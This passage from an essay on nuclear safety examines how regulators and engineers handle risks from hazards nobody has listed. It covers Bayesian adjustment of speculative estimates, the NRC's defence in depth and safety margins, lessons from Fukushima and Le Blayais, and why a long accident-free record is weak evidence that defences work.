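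Defenders can meet the second reply by making the proposal more exact. They can start from the assumption that the difference in value between two options is probably small and equally likely to favour either one. If this starting assumption is a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and an argument gives an estimate $d$ with a standard error of $s$, then

$$\text{revised estimate} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s^2}\,d$$

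Suppose the regulator choosing between the plants sets $\sigma$ at £1 million a year and applies the formula separately to listed and unlisted hazards. If the estimated saving of £1 million a year on pipe accidents has a standard error of £0.5 million, the revised estimate is £0.8 million. An analyst might use a speculative argument to estimate that the new plant's unlisted accidents would cost an extra £100 million a year, with a standard error of £1 billion. The revised estimate of that cost is about £100 a year, far less than the saving, so the regulator should choose the new plant.

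The defence of the starting assumption is practical too. A gambler has drawn 99 balls from a box of 100, all of them red, and has to bet on the last. If she began by assuming that every sequence of red and blue was equally likely, she must still give the last ball a 50% chance of being red. If she began by favouring simple patterns, she can be almost certain that it is red. She can't determine from her draws which assumption was correct, but she has a practical reason to adopt the second, because only the second allows her to learn from them.

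This argument is more persuasive for the gambler than for the regulator. A catch-all for catastrophic accidents is supposed to cover large differences between options. A regulator who assumes that such differences are very improbable has assumed away most of the problem, and her wish to reach a decision is not evidence for that assumption. The argument also supports less than it seems to, because it is based on trusting solid evidence over fragile speculation, and the rocket record is fairly solid evidence that new designs have more unforeseen failures. A regulator who followed the argument could dismiss an elaborate story about how the new cooling system might fail, but she should keep a general allowance for new designs.

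### What nuclear engineers do

Drouin and colleagues divide uncertainty into three kinds: uncertainty about a model's numbers, uncertainty about what the model leaves out, and "model uncertainty", which arises when experts disagree about how to represent some part of the plant. Experts disagree, for example, about how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave when they lose cooling. Because experts can describe the alternative models, analysts can either adopt one that most experts accept or repeat the calculation with each plausible model and see whether the decision changes.

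Drouin and colleagues conclude that no analysis, probabilistic or not, will work for failures that nobody knows about. The NRC instead uses defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring to cover what the PRA omits. Any change to a plant should preserve its defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that one failure is not enough to cause a disaster) and its safety margins, such as pipes that can withstand more pressure than anyone expects. The change should also comply with current regulations and have an acceptable effect on the estimated risk. Afterwards, the owner should monitor the plant's performance and correct any problem that appears.

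Siu illustrates the principles with the Greek myth of Daedalus, who made wings from feathers and wax. No regulations covered the wings, they had no defence in depth, nobody knew their safety margins, and the list of ways they could fail was incomplete. Monitoring was possible, but a warning that the wax had begun to melt would have come too late to help Icarus.

The NRC also asks for more justification as the estimated risk gets closer to the limit. A result of about a tenth of the limit or less gets the lightest review. For a result close to the limit, the staff expect extra protective measures and will probably audit the model. The invented plant, at 0.008 against a limit of 0.009, would get this closer review. A plant at 0.0009 would stay below the limit as long as its unlisted risk was less than nine times its listed risk, which is the highest ratio in NASA's guidelines. The gap below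 the limit can therefore allow for unlisted hazards, as a catch-all would, although the NRC doesn't present it as one. The staff's detailed review of completeness, by contrast, deals with omissions that somebody has named.

Physical protection has an advantage over the other approaches because it improves the options instead of just comparing them. With a catch-all of 0.006 and accidents that cost £1 billion, the new plant had an expected loss of £8.6 million a year. Suppose that it has room for a barrier that would halve the damage from any accident, listed or not, and that the familiar plant does not. The barrier would cut the new plant's expected loss to £4.3 million, compared with £5.6 million for the familiar plant, so the new plant would be better as long as the barrier cost less than £1.3 million a year. The engineers have to believe that the barrier will work against unlisted accidents,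 but they can make this comparison without describing those accidents.

Engineers also have to decide when to stop adding protection. Every layer costs money, and some layers create new hazards, as when a sprinkler system floods electrical equipment. The NRC's principles don't include a figure for how much protection is enough. To judge whether a third barrier is worth its price, engineers still need at least a rough estimate of the catch-all, the risk from unlisted hazards that remains after the second.

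### Do these defences work against hazards no one has described?

Protection can work against an unimagined hazard if it acts on the effects of an accident rather than one particular cause. A containment building holds in radioactive material whatever melted the fuel, and a portable pump can add water whatever disabled the permanent ones. At Fukushima, workers used fire engines to pump water into the reactors. The plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, later testified that he had never opened the accident management manual. According to Siu, fuel damage began after 52 hours in Unit 3 and 89 hours in Unit 2, compared with one hour in a model of an American plant that loses all power and where no one tries to limit the accident. The plants differ, but equipment and improvisation seem to have delayed the damage considerably, though they did not prevent the meltdowns. When the pressure in one reactor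 finally fell far enough for a fire engine to pump water in, the engine had run out of fuel.

Measures aimed at a particular cause are less adaptable. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a fire watch, a person who looks out for fires while a fire barrier is missing. A fire watch helps against a slow-growing fire but not against a violent electrical fault. Since it can fail against a different type of fire, nobody should count on it against hazards other than fire.

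Even general protection can fail if one event gets past several layers. In December 1999 a storm drove water over and around the dike at the Le Blayais nuclear plant in France. The water burst through a fire door and disabled pumps for emergency cooling and for the containment sprays at two reactors. Those systems had different purposes, but all of them had to stay dry. The remaining layers were enough to prevent a meltdown.

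The same flood shows the limits of monitoring. Siu describes it as a precursor to the Fukushima accident 11 years later. He also lists a 1977 event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio as a precursor to Three Mile Island, and a 1975 event at Leningrad as a precursor to Chernobyl. Each precursor happened at a different plant from the later accident, so monitoring could have helped only if people elsewhere had realised that the event applied to them. That is easier in hindsight, because Siu also lists more than a dozen other notable events, and engineers at the time couldn't know which of them mattered most.

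A long record without accidents is weak evidence that the defences work. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study people who act on a mistaken view of cause and effect. In one example, a colonial governor in India pays for dead cobras, so local people breed them for the money. The number of cobras rises, and he learns that his policy was a mistake. In another, a tribe performs a ritual every morning because its members believe that the sun won't rise without it. They have never missed a day, so every sunrise confirms their belief. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which people do what seems best given their beliefs and see nothing that gives them reason to change those beliefs, even if the beliefs are wrong.

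Engineers could be in the same position. They would see forty quiet years whether their defences had stopped every unlisted hazard or no such hazard had ever arisen. The tribe could find out by missing one morning. Nobody can remove a reactor's containment and wait, but engineers can test individual layers, for instance by switching off a pump during a shutdown to see whether the backup starts. These tests can only include challenges that somebody has thought of. Siu also recommends active searches that work backwards from a bad outcome. For example, engineers who ask what single event could disable every pump may find a weakness without starting from a list of hazards.

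Better evidence would come from surprises that the defences stopped. Suppose 50 plants run for 40 years each, and unlisted hazards cause trouble at each plant about once in 50 years, making 40 surprises in all. If the defences stop 36 of them, four become serious accidents, a rate of 0.002 per plant-year. Someone who recorded all 40 surprises could estimate that the defences stop about 90%, with a standard error of around five percentage points. The accidents alone couldn't provide this estimate, because four accidents could also result from four surprises and defences that stopped none. A regulator could use the figure to decide whether another layer of defence was worthwhile, but it describes only the surprises these plants have already had. If the next one can disable every layer at once, as the tsunami nearly did, the chance of stopping it may be much lower than 90%.
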